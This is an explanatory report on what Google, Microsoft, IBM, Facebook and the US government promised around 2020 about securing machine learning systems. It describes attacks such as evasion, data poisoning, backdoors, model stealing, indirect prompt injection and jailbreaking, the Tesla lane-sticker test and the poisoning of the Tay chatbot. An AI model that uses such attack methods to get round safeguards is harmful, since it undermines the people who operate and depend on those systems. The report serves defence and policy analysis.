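# Industry and government commitments to securing machine learning systems around 2020: what they covered and how they were carried out

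## The attacks on machine learning systems and the promises made by 2020

A machine learning system is a product or service whose behavior comes partly from a model fitted to data. The system includes the model, the data, and the code and infrastructure around them. Spam filters, driver assistance and chatbots are examples. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make such systems fail or leak information, and how to defend against them. By 2020 the subject had spread beyond universities. Google, Microsoft, IBM and Facebook had each made some public statement about securing their machine learning systems, and the United States and the European Union had named the security and safety of AI as priorities. The value of those statements depends on what they covered, which is hard to judge without knowing what an attacker can do.

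### Why a learned system is a different target

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and an attacker usually looks for a mistake in them. A typical mistake is the buffer overflow, where a program accepts more data than it has room for and the surplus overwrites other data in memory. Once someone finds the faulty code, the programmer can correct it and release a patch.

A machine learning system learns its most important rules from examples, rather than having programmers write them. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Even if the training code has no bugs, the resulting model can fail in ways that an attacker can find and exploit. The attacker can tamper with the data the model learns from, or send it crafted queries after training.

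CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates reports of security flaws, issued a note about models trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC attributed the flaw to the algorithm itself and wrote that machine learning of this type "can always be fooled or manipulated if the adversary can interact with it". It is less clear how much interaction an attacker needs. There was still no general solution in 2025, when Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST. They observe that the widely used algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can offer, and that developers mostly adopt defenses because they appear to work.

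A model that someone can fool can be vulnerable in the sense that security teams use. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone violate a system's explicit or implicit security policy. Design decisions and changes in the environment can cause vulnerabilities, as can software defects. People can easily disagree about what a system's implicit policy is, as Tesla's response to a 2019 demonstration showed.

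### The attack types in the 2019 taxonomy

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written by a team from Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven ways an attacker can make a machine learning system fail and six ways it can fail without an attacker. Microsoft and several later writers worked from this list. More than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in two years, too many for engineers or lawyers to follow. When the team tried out an early version, developers and lawyers kept interpreting the new attacks as familiar ones, such as the theft of data from a server. This is misleading because in seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker sends queries or contributes data, as any user may, without breaking any technical access rule.

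In an evasion attack, which the taxonomy calls a perturbation attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. For instance, adding noise to an X-ray image can change the model's reading from "normal" to "abnormal". The taxonomy has a separate entry for evasion with physical objects, such as sunglasses whose pattern stops a face recognition system from identifying the wearer.

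Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In the taxonomy's example, researchers attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. With malicious records at a rate of 8%, they changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients. Defenses against evasion may offer no protection against poisoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that a model may still carry a backdoor planted through its training data even after adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them.

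Three further attacks need only queries and patience:

- Model stealing means rebuilding a working copy of a model from its answers. Researchers copied a credit-risk model on the BigML service with 1,150 queries, in under ten minutes. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in guidance for Microsoft's engineers, point out that a thief can then use the copy to prepare evasion attacks offline, out of the owner's sight.
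- Model inversion recovers training data. The attacker searches for the input to which the model gives the highest confidence for a chosen label. Starting from a name and access to a face recognition model, researchers reconstructed faces so well that online workers could pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.
- Membership inference reveals whether a given record was in the training data. The taxonomy's example is a model trained on hospital records, where merely learning that someone's record was in the set may disclose that they were a patient.

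The last group looks more like conventional hacking. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a model, dataset or software library before the victim downloads it. Few organizations train large models from scratch, so a poisoned download can reach many of them. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a check of a public collection of models for the Caffe toolkit. One model's digital fingerprint did not match the one its authors had published, which suggested tampering, and 22 models had no fingerprint to check. An attacker can also exploit an ordinary bug in the software the model depends on, for example with a corrupt image file that causes a buffer overflow in an image library.

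One of the remaining three entries is reprogramming, in which special queries make a model do a job its owner didn't intend. In the other two, a malicious company that supplies the model recovers a customer's training data or plants a backdoor in the model.

The list of known attacks has grown since 2020. Vassilev and colleagues add attacks on systems that generate text, including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will later read. They also cover the security of agents, which are systems that take actions such as browsing the web. A company's promise in 2020 to protect against the known attacks therefore covered fewer attacks than the same promise would now.

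### Evasion stated exactly

Evasion has a formal definition, and the definition explains why claims of protection are so hard to check. Let *f* be the trained model, which gives each input *x* a label *f*(*x*), and let *D* measure the distance between two inputs. An adversarial example for *x* is an input *x′* such that

*D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*),

where *ε* is a small number that limits the change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label *t* needs *f*(*x′*) = *t*. For images, *D* is often the largest change to any single pixel. The reasoning is that so small a change cannot alter what the picture really shows, so if the model had *x* right, a new label must be an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that papers differ over whether the model must have labeled *x* correctly in the first place.

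A common measure of robustness follows from this. For each input *x* with true label *y*, take the permitted change that does the most damage, and then average over inputs:

E[ max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ], with the maximum over all *x′* such that *D*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*,

where *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The trouble is the maximum. Testers can estimate average performance from a few hundred samples, but they can rarely compute the worst case exactly, so they attack the model as hard as they can and report the worst result they found. Random testing is a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. They add that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defenses to be badly tested. A common fault was to try only standard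 attacks, when a real adversary would study the defense and adapt.

The definition also assumes that attackers make only small changes, which the paper calls "highly limited" as a description of real attackers. Someone disguising a malicious program has no reason to keep the change small, provided that the program still does its damage. The paper defends the assumption on the grounds that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, while success against small changes proves much less. A company could therefore honestly report good results on this measure and still have an insecure product.

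### Tay and the Tesla stickers

Two incidents helped bring these attacks to companies' attention. The first involved Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot that the company took offline after it posted racist and otherwise abusive messages on Twitter. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Microsoft unveiled Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016 and apologized for it that Friday.

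In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users in the first 24 hours and admitted to "a critical oversight". Microsoft had tested Tay beforehand, with filters, user studies and stress tests. But it said it ran the stress tests to make talking with Tay a positive experience, which is a different aim from finding out what a hostile crowd could do.

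The Next Web (2016) noted that Microsoft never explained what the vulnerability was. The usual explanation came later. Siva Kumar and colleagues class the episode as poisoning because Tay learned from some of its past conversations, which let abusive users shape its future ones. Two of those authors worked at Microsoft and the explanation is plausible, but the company did not include it in its 2016 account.

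In interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked 28 organizations which attack would hurt them most. Poisoning was the most common answer, chosen by 10, followed by model stealing, chosen by 6. They suggest that poisoning may have come first because Tay was so well known, and one financial technology company mentioned Tay by name.

In the second incident, reported in March 2019, a Chinese team at Tencent Keen Security Lab put a few small stickers on the road surface at an intersection (*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, 2019). A Tesla in Autosteer mode treated them as the continuation of its right-hand lane line. Halfway across, it treated the true left-hand line of its lane as the right-hand one and steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. The team had broken into the car's computer to study its vision system, but an attacker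 could repeat this with only stickers.

Tencent Keen Security Lab could make the car miss a real lane line only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and it concluded that lane recognition was robust in ordinary conditions. The software that controls the wipers was less robust. A barely visible change to the camera image raised the network's "rainy" score from 0.0113 to 0.8204.

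Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern", since a driver can override Autopilot at any moment and should be ready to. Neither side disputed what the car had done, but they disagreed about what counts as the system. The stickers break a security policy if the software has to stay in its lane unaided, but not if the system includes an attentive driver. If a company alone defines what its system includes, it can also decide how many vulnerabilities the system has.

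### What companies already had for ordinary software

Software companies had long had routines for handling flaws in ordinary code, and most of the promises of 2020 borrowed vocabulary from those routines. In the interview study, Siva Kumar and colleagues trace the best-known routine to July 2001, when the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server by exploiting a one-line error. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and paired its developers with security experts. That work led to the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security practices for each stage of building software. The study reports that known vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. That figure comes from a Microsoft team and covers only Microsoft's products, but Google, IBM and Facebook had all adopted some form of the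 SDL.

In red teaming, people play the attacker and try to make a system fail so that its owner learns how it can fail. In the SDL, red teaming complements threat modeling, in which developers list the possible attacks and the harm each could do. The red team then shows how likely an attack is to succeed.

When someone finds a flaw, it receives a CVE identifier, a public number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10. For example, a flaw in Internet Explorer that let outsiders run their own code is CVE-2020-0674 and has a score of 7.5. A company's security team uses a bug bar, a table for deciding which incoming reports count as security flaws and how severe they are. Marshall and colleagues wrote the machine learning supplement to Microsoft's bug bar in November 2019. Its entry on poisoning describes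 an attacker who submits antivirus software as a malware sample so that a classifier learns to block it.

### The June 2020 passage and its footnotes

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Kendra Albert, 2020) examines whether people who test these systems risk breaking American hacking law. Its introduction, dating from June 2020, also contains the most compact statement of what companies and governments had promised, with a footnote for each claim. It states that Google, IBM, Facebook and Microsoft "have committed to investing in securing machine learning systems", that the United States was treating the security and safety of AI as a top priority in developing its regulation, and that the European Union had released a full set of non-binding checklists.

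| Who had committed | What the footnote points to |
|---|---|
| Google | A page of recommended practices for responsible AI |
| IBM | A security architecture for its Watson products |
| Facebook | A news report that mentions the company's "AI Red Team" |
| Microsoft | A guidance document on securing AI and machine learning |
| United States | A draft White House memo on regulating AI |
| European Union | Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI |

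The footnotes quote from all of these except IBM's, and no quotation mentions a budget, a deadline or a number of staff. "Committed to investing" seems to be the authors' own interpretation. A few months earlier, the interview study, which has the same first author, said more weakly that Google, Microsoft and IBM had "signaled" initiatives. Siva Kumar worked at Microsoft, one of the four companies. The passage is still usable, but it is a summary by an interested party in a paper about something else, and the paper is imprecise elsewhere. It says the stickers made the Tesla veer "off the highway", but the test took place at an intersection and the car ended up in the oncoming lane.

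### How to judge a commitment

Under the broad definition that the passage allows, a commitment is any public statement by a company or government that it will secure machine learning systems, from a principle to a binding rule. All six texts meet this definition but have very little else in common, and four questions help to distinguish them.

The commitments differ in whom they bind. Advice to outside developers binds no one, including the company that publishes it. A change to a company's own security development lifecycle (SDL) binds its engineers, at least until the company changes it again. A government text may bind a regulator, a supplier or no one.

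A promise to resist evasion does not cover poisoning or model theft, and a promise about one product line does not cover the others. A promise may also concern threats from AI rather than threats to it. The news report in the Facebook footnote describes a team that studies the threats AI poses to the company, which need not include attacks on the company's own models.

The draft American memo, as quoted in the footnote, tells agencies to "be mindful of" security risks, and an agency could comply without doing anything visible. An outsider could look for evidence that an agency had kept a promise of specific action, such as funding, a test before release or a deadline for fixing reported flaws.

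Evidence that a promise was carried out could include a budget line, a red team's account of what it attacked and found, a CVE entry for a flaw in a model, written terms that protect outside testers, or a survey showing that engineers had changed how they work. It is harder to show that a system is secure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" because the defender has to establish that no attack works. A company that reports having tested its models therefore also needs to say who played the attacker, how much they knew about the defenses and what they were allowed to try.

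## What Google, Microsoft, IBM and Facebook promised, and what they spent

Between 2018 and 2021, the four companies published principles, guidance, free tools and news about their teams, and offered a small amount of research money. Microsoft published far more than the others, so its record is the easiest to check and criticize. The others may have done just as much work internally.

### Advice from Google and IBM

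The March 2019 version of Google's *Responsible AI Practices*, a web page of advice, lists security as one of four qualities that developers should build into AI systems, along with fairness, interpretability and privacy. It comes closest to a promise when it states that Google is "committed to making progress in the responsible development of AI" and to sharing its research and tools. The general recommendations include checking raw data for mistakes, testing each component separately and monitoring a system after release. A team that followed them might well notice poisoned data, but they seem intended to prevent accidents rather than attacks.

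In June 2019 Google restated the practices for NIST, which was planning the US government's role in setting AI standards. Google (2019) said that the practices reflected current research, that some might not be suitable as standards, and that it expected to keep revising them. This was reasonable in a young field, but it left outsiders with no fixed commitments to hold Google to. Google did recommend recruiting trusted testers to attack a system, but it listed this under fairness, as a way to find bias.

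Google's *Responsible Development of AI* calls adversarial attacks one of the biggest threats to AI systems, but adds that they are "very difficult and hence not (yet) widespread". Google used the term only for evasion through changes too small for a person to see. In October 2020, Microsoft reported a notable increase over four years in attacks on commercial machine learning systems, but gave no figures. The two companies may have meant different things by attacks, because Google's definition excludes feeding abuse to a chatbot and copying a model through its public interface, neither of which requires invisible changes.

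IBM's document described the security architecture for its Watson products. Such a document can help buyers by explaining how a supplier protects a service, but it is weak evidence that IBM had committed to investing in anything further.

### Microsoft's guidance for engineers

In February 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced the paper *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*, meant for heads of security engineering across the industry. Microsoft warned that attackers don't need to break into a dataset if anyone can contribute to it. If they add enough correctly formatted records, the system gradually comes to treat them as trustworthy. Microsoft also wanted AI systems to have forensic capabilities, so that engineers could later work out which data had influenced a decision.

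The announcement gives the goal of "driving new research investigations and product security investments across Microsoft". This is close to the wording of the June 2020 passage, "committed to investing", but Microsoft specified no amount, product or date for this goal. On the paper's download page, Microsoft (2024) calls the contents "early thinking".

The threat-modeling guidance of November 2019 was more useful in practice. Marshall and colleagues wrote it for design reviews, the meetings where security engineers question the people building a product. They wanted data scientists and security engineers to be able to discuss these attacks without first learning each other's field, so much of the text consists of questions. Examples include how a team would know if someone had poisoned its data, whether it could go back to an earlier version of the model, and whether the model returns raw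 confidence scores, which an attacker could record and use to copy it.

The rest lists attacks, each with possible defenses, a counterpart from ordinary security and a severity rating. One suggested defense is a minimum time between queries, to slow attackers who need many tries to get the wrong label they want. It has no effect on attackers who probe offline.

Marshall and colleagues describe the defenses as steps "in use today to protect Microsoft products and services". That seems overstated, because several entries only summarize an academic paper and don't mention a product that uses the method. They recommend differential privacy against membership inference, which adds noise so that no single record noticeably affects the results. But they call differential privacy "a nascent field at Microsoft" and advise the company to invest in research on it.

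One of the few detailed outside reviews came early in 2020 from Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling. His post *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) welcomed the documents but criticized their heavy use of review questions, which suggested that a security adviser would arrive just before release. He preferred to ask questions while a team could still change its plans, such as "*Will* you be training from user-supplied inputs?" He also disputed the 2019 taxonomy's view that altering an X-ray image takes no special privileges, because the attacker would still need permission to write the altered image back into the hospital's records. His objection means that some of these attacks depend on an ordinary break-in first, though evasion is still a real threat.

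Marshall and colleagues presented their guidance as a reference that they would update as threats changed. A Microsoft engineer who gave poor answers to all of its questions could still release the product, unless another company rule prevented it.

### Facebook's red team

Facebook wrote in *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* that it had assigned its AI red team to anticipate problems with deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated by AI to show people doing things they never did. In a post about a deepfake detection contest, Facebook's chief technology officer identified Cristian Canton Ferrer as the team's leader. Facebook reported that the contest drew more than 2,000 participants and produced more than 35,000 detection models.

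Most of this is defense against other people's AI. It overlaps with attacks on machine learning systems because a deepfake detector is a model, and a forger who adjusts a video until the detector classifies it as genuine has carried out an evasion attack. A named team with a named leader is also better evidence of commitment than a principle, because someone has to pay the team's salaries. But Facebook described the team's task as thinking ahead and anticipating problems, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the team had failed at that.

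### Free tools and a contest

IBM contributed more to the field through software than through documents. In 2018 its researchers released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defenses that developers can run on their own models. Microsoft used the library in Counterfit, a program released in 2021 that helps security staff run such attacks. The first version combined IBM's library with another called TextAttack. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) describes Counterfit as "born out of our own need" to assess the company's AI systems, which suggests that Microsoft was already testing them.

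The first version offered only evasion attacks, against models that take tables, images or text. Later in 2021 Microsoft added model inversion, inference attacks and model stealing, along with support for models that read web pages or Windows programs. Testers could attack with full knowledge of a model's internals or only by sending it queries. Microsoft's list doesn't include poisoning, the attack that organizations in its own interview study feared most.

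Microsoft acknowledged the limits of such tools, writing that too much reliance on academic attacks against models "oversimplifies the problem in practice", because attackers can also target the data, the supply chain and the people who run the system. So alongside the new Counterfit it released a framework for assessing risk across a system's whole life, from data collection to recovery after a failure. Microsoft's *AI risk assessment* recommends using the text to "start the discussion" about securing AI systems.

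Microsoft also sponsored a yearly contest in getting malware past detection models. *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) describes that year's two rounds. From June 15 to July 23, contestants submitted detectors, which had to catch real malware without too many false alarms. From August 6 to September 18, contestants attacked a set of hosted detectors, including the successful entries from the first round, and saw only each detector's verdict. The organizers then ran the disguised malware in an isolated environment to check that it still worked. Attackers who needed fewer queries could rank higher.

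This was closer to real attacks than changing pixels in an image. Winners had to publish their methods so defenders could learn from them. But the announcement doesn't name any Microsoft product as a target, and the results provided little evidence of how secure the company's own systems were.

### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalog of ways to attack machine learning systems. They modeled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of hackers' methods, which security analysts already knew well. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) explains that each column is a tactic, or type of activity, and each cell is a technique belonging to it. The reconnaissance column, for example, covers learning about a model from research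 papers, code repositories and press releases, or by experimenting with the application that uses it.

The intended readers were security analysts, who watch an organization's systems for signs of attack. Microsoft had found that many of them saw attacks on machine learning as a future problem. To persuade them otherwise, Microsoft and MITRE began with techniques they had vetted as effective against systems in use. VentureBeat reported that the case studies included Tay and an evasion attack on the email security company Proofpoint. Microsoft also contributed from its own experience that attackers who copy a model usually do so to plan an evasion attack, and that they combine the new techniques with old ones such as phishing.

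In an interview for the launch, MITRE's chief futurist, Charles Clancy, said that people often overstate the risks of AI and that attackers seldom turn to it first. He still supported the project because he thought AI was spreading quickly and should be made as safe as possible.

Eleven organizations joined Microsoft and MITRE: Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Google and Facebook were not among them. The partners seem to have shared the work unequally, since MITRE's *Contributors* lists 13 people from Microsoft, five from MITRE and one from IBM.

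The partners took on almost no obligations. MITRE's *Feedback and Contact Information* calls the matrix a "first-cut attempt" and invites anyone to propose changes. Outside researchers could submit studies of attacks on systems hosted by Amazon, Microsoft, Google or IBM, and could still publish their work elsewhere. But neither Microsoft's launch post nor MITRE's required partners to report attacks on their own systems or to test their products against the matrix. One possible reason is that a duty to disclose would have driven organizations away. Clancy argued that they would share real incidents only through a neutral party they trusted to protect their privacy.

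Eidson reports in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* that McAfee, Palo Alto Networks, Citadel AI and several others joined the work on the matrix in the spring of 2021 for version 2.0, which was renamed MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). The new version had more case studies and an interactive layout. Siva Kumar, who worked on it at Microsoft, told Eidson that the company continuously assessed its critical AI systems by automating parts of ATLAS with its own open-source tool. Microsoft published no results with this statement.

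ATLAS later added other kinds of material. MITRE's *ATLAS* lists its sources as real-world observations, red-team demonstrations and academic work on what is possible, so an entry doesn't prove that a criminal has used the technique. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) covers attacks on generative AI, including jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that a language model ignores its restrictions, and tensor steganography, which hides data in the numbers that make up a model. By November 2024 the developers of MISP, an open-source platform for sharing information about threats between organizations, had added the ATLAS techniques, so analysts who use MISP can label an attack on a model in the same way as any other attack.

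### The $300,000 grant call and the billions for cybersecurity

Very little of what the four companies offered came with a sum attached.

| Kind of offer | Examples from 2018 to 2021 |
|---|---|
| Principle | Google's commitment to responsible AI; Microsoft's aim of "product security investments" |
| Guidance | Google's practices page; Microsoft's threat-modeling guidance and risk framework; IBM's Watson security architecture |
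| Tool | IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox; Microsoft's Counterfit; the Threat Matrix |
| Team | Facebook's AI red team; Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team |
| Money | Microsoft's $300,000 grant call; $6,000 in contest prizes |

The prizes in each round of the 2020 contest were credits for Microsoft's cloud service, worth $2,500 for the winner and $500 for the runner-up. Microsoft described this small sponsorship as "one of several investments in Trustworthy Machine Learning".

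The only substantial sum is the $300,000 for Microsoft's grant call. Microsoft listed that money among its steps toward securing machine learning systems when it launched the Threat Matrix. But the call mainly sought research on using AI to help customers defend their organizations against attackers, according to a notice that appears to describe the same call. ICICS, a computing institute at the University of British Columbia, circulated the notice, which gave a deadline of May 1, 2020.

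Microsoft (2021) lists three winning projects for 2020. Dawn Song and Peng Gao, at Berkeley, proposed a system to gather published reports about cyberattacks and extract usable knowledge from them. Nick Heard, at Imperial College London, wanted to model the normal behavior of computers on a network so that defenders could spot unusual activity. Only Nicolas Papernot's project, at the University of Toronto, dealt with attacks on machine learning itself. He planned to study inputs manipulated during training or use, as well as attacks that recover training data or copy a model. His methods included watermarking models and making them "unlearn" data.

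Within a year, Microsoft (2021) had halved the funding for the next round, to a total of up to $150,000, and asked for research on phishing instead of attacks on machine learning systems. Both winning projects were about detecting deceptive messages and web pages.

At the time, Microsoft put its yearly spending on cybersecurity at more than $1 billion. The grant call comes to at most

$300,000 / $1,000,000,000 = 0.0003, or 0.03%,

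which is three cents in every hundred dollars. If the three projects shared the money equally, the one on attacks against machine learning received about a cent.

The ratio understates Microsoft's spending on security because it counts only what the company gave to universities, while nearly all the cost of this work is salaries. Microsoft paid the people who wrote the threat-modeling guidance, the 13 named contributors to the Threat Matrix and the Azure team that assessed its important machine learning systems. If one security engineer costs an employer $300,000 a year, a team of ten would cost ten times as much as the grant call every year. Microsoft didn't publish what it actually spent.

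The US government was a much bigger source of money for university research on these attacks than Microsoft's program. In 2018, the National Science Foundation put $10 million over five years into a university center for trustworthy machine learning, according to EnterpriseTech's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018). As a rough comparison, that is $2 million a year, nearly seven times the total funding in Microsoft's call.

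The general cybersecurity pledges were far larger. At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft promised $20 billion over five years and Google $10 billion. According to the White House's summary, Microsoft's money was for building security into products from the start and providing advanced security tools, while Google's was for stricter control of access to networks, the software supply chain and open-source software. The summary doesn't mention securing machine learning systems in connection with either pledge. Google still referred readers to its $10 billion commitment in a later paper on AI and security. Some of that money may well have protected models, since they run on the same networks as everything else, but the totals don't show how much.

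Facebook's figure is even harder to use because it covers teams and technology for safety as well as security. *Facebook Says It Invested $13 Billion to Address Safety, Security, Misinformation* (Isenberg, 2021) relayed the company's statement that it had spent more than $13 billion since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on safety and security. Facebook also presented the total together with its work on misinformation, so the figure isn't useful for judging how well the company protected its models.

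### Were the early steps worth anything?

The companies' commitments were probably useful, though more for what they gave the field than as promises. In Microsoft's interviews, 25 of 28 organizations said that they lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems, and most companies had no researchers in the subject. A free library, a common list of attacks and a set of review questions gave them somewhere to start, and each made the next easier to build. Microsoft built Counterfit on IBM's library and later used its own software to automate parts of ATLAS. In Microsoft's announcement of the risk framework, an engineer at Boston Consulting Group said that his firm already followed the framework's best practices, which is some evidence of use, although it comes from a supporter quoted in the company's own post.

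There is also a case for not making rules too early. Google told NIST that its practices would change as research did, and they had to. A detailed standard written in 2020 would not have covered indirect prompt injection.

None of these commitments was binding. A company could contribute to the Threat Matrix, publish a page of good practices and still leave a known weakness in its product for years without breaking a promise. Success was also hard to measure. Microsoft reported that organizations of all sizes had "heavily downloaded" Counterfit, but it gave no number, and a download doesn't show that anyone ran the program or fixed the weaknesses it found.

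The objection seems right about the companies' own products, which most readers would take "committed" in the June 2020 passage to refer to. It is weaker when applied to the tools and vocabulary, because engineers need to be told what model stealing is before a company can reasonably require them to check for it.

### What the companies promise in 2025 and 2026

By 2024 Microsoft had turned part of its advice into a rule for its own staff. Microsoft (2024) reported that it had updated the threat-modeling requirement in its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to cover threats specific to AI and machine learning, and had made its Responsible AI Standard, an internal set of rules, mandatory for product teams. It also reported that all its generative AI products went through several rounds of red teaming. This commitment is much firmer than the one from 2019, but customers have to rely on Microsoft's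 own account of whether teams follow the rules.

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a wider revision, "SDL for AI". It rests on six pillars, such as research, policy and continuous improvement, which are too general to check. The six technical areas are more specific:

- threat modeling for AI
- monitoring of what AI systems do
- protection of the data that a system keeps in memory
- identities and permissions for agents
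- procedures for releasing models
- ways to shut a system down safely

Microsoft also wrote that training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, need the same protection as source code. It promised practical guidance on the six areas "in the coming months", so the February text was an outline.

Microsoft insisted that the SDL for AI is "a way of working, not a checklist", arguing that AI systems vary too much for one list of requirements and that engineers who tick boxes stop thinking. The argument has some merit, but a customer or regulator needs some kind of list to check whether a team did the work, and the February announcement doesn't contain one.

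In 2026 Microsoft still hosted its 2019 threat-modeling guidance and taxonomy. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* refers developers of generative AI applications that handle sensitive data to the 2019 guidance, although that guidance was written before such applications were common. In a separate post, Microsoft acknowledges that AI systems, especially agents, break many of the assumptions behind traditional threat modeling.

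In 2019, the introduction to Google's practices page listed fairness, interpretability, privacy and security. The current version, *Responsible AI practices*, replaces "security" with "safety", though Google tells developers that the safety section covers protection from attacks. Most of the detail is now in the Secure AI Framework, which Google (2025) wrote for security professionals, developers and data scientists. The framework covers poisoning, evasion and prompt injection, a wider range than the invisible changes in Google's earlier definition. Google Cloud gives its customers similar advice, such as protecting data preparation and model training systems from tampering.

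Google has also begun to describe its own conduct. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) lists the Secure AI Framework among the policies that follow from the company's AI Principles. In a white paper on carrying out the framework, Google explains how it applies "security assurance" to AI development, which means checking whether its protections enforce its security policies. Unlike the 2019 page, the white paper describes checks whose results an outsider could at least ask Google for.

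IBM's closest later document is a 2024 framework for securing generative AI. Like most of the earlier documents, it offers guidance, advising organizations to protect their data, their models and the way people use them. Facebook, now Meta, published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It mainly covers the harm people could do with a very capable model, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons. As with the red team in 2020, Meta wrote more about threats from AI than about attacks on its own systems.

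## What the United States government promised, and whom it bound

Unlike Google and Microsoft, the US government can order others to secure their systems. In its main texts on AI from 2019 to 2021, it gave such orders only to its own agencies and did not require private companies to secure their models. The president and the White House budget office instructed federal departments, two research agencies funded work on attacks and defenses, and a standards agency and an advisory commission published advice.

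### The 2019 executive order

In February 2019, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, a written instruction to the executive branch that set six objectives for federal work on AI. Most of them concern research, data, training and competition with other countries, but the one on technical standards required agencies to ensure that standards "minimize vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors".

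The White House gave NIST, the standards agency, 180 days to plan the government's part in developing such standards. NIST dated its plan August 9, 2019, a day before the deadline, but the standards themselves had yet to be developed.

Agencies that fund research also had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets, but the White House set no amount for security. Like most executive orders, this one ends with a clause that gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. If an agency neglected the objective on standards, it was mainly up to the president's staff to object.

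### The memo on regulating private AI

The order also required a memo on how agencies should regulate AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and reviews their regulations. OMB's acting director released a draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), for public comment in January 2020. The draft set out ten principles, the ninth of which is "Safety and Security".

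Siva Kumar and colleagues cited this draft for their statement that the United States was making AI security a top priority. The draft supports this only weakly, because it applies the words "a high priority" to promoting innovation and growth, and lists security as one of ten things for agencies to take into account.

OMB issued the final memo, M-21-06, on November 17, 2020, about 15 months after the deadline in the executive order. Vought told agencies to "promote the development of AI systems that are safe, secure, and operate as intended". He said they should encourage developers to consider security from design through operation, and should pay particular attention to controls that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in AI systems. These three standard aims of information security fit the theft of training data better than evasion, because someone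 can mislead a car by putting stickers on a road without reading, altering or blocking anything stored in the car.

The wording changed between the two versions:

| Subject | Draft, January 2020 | Final memo, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of systems | Methods for "guaranteeing" it | Methods for "providing" it |
| Hostile use of AI | Against a regulated company's AI technology | Against a regulated company |
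| What to be mindful of | Safety and security risks | Safety and security risks and vulnerabilities |
| Voluntary standards | Agencies "should" prefer them | Agencies "must" prefer them |

Dropping "guaranteeing" was reasonable, since nobody could guarantee that a model would withstand every attack, and adding "vulnerabilities" brought the wording a little closer to that of security teams. But the final memo no longer singles out attacks on a company's AI, and its firmest instructions are about restraint. OMB used "should" throughout the security principle, but used "must" in telling agencies to avoid needlessly hampering innovation and to prefer voluntary standards, which companies and other interested parties develop together.

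The memo covers AI developed and used outside the federal government, but its instructions are addressed only to the heads of agencies. Suppose a carmaker sold a driver-assistance system that stickers could mislead. The road-safety regulator had to consider security when deciding whether to write a rule, but the carmaker had no new duty until the regulator wrote one. Vought expressly allowed the regulator to take no action if it decided that existing rules were enough or that the costs of a new rule would outweigh its benefits.

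Agencies with regulatory powers had to send OMB a plan by May 17, 2021, and post it online. Each plan had to list the agency's legal authority over AI, the information it collected from companies, the AI applications it considered most important, any barriers its existing rules created, and any new rules under consideration. OMB didn't ask what attacks an agency had seen in its industry or how companies there protected their models.

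### The order on the government's own AI

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), signed on December 3, was the last of these texts and the firmest. It covers AI that federal agencies use themselves, which the OMB memo had left out. Agencies "shall ensure" that their AI applications are safe, secure and resilient, including against "adversarial manipulation". They also have to test the applications regularly and should keep some means of switching off those that misbehave.

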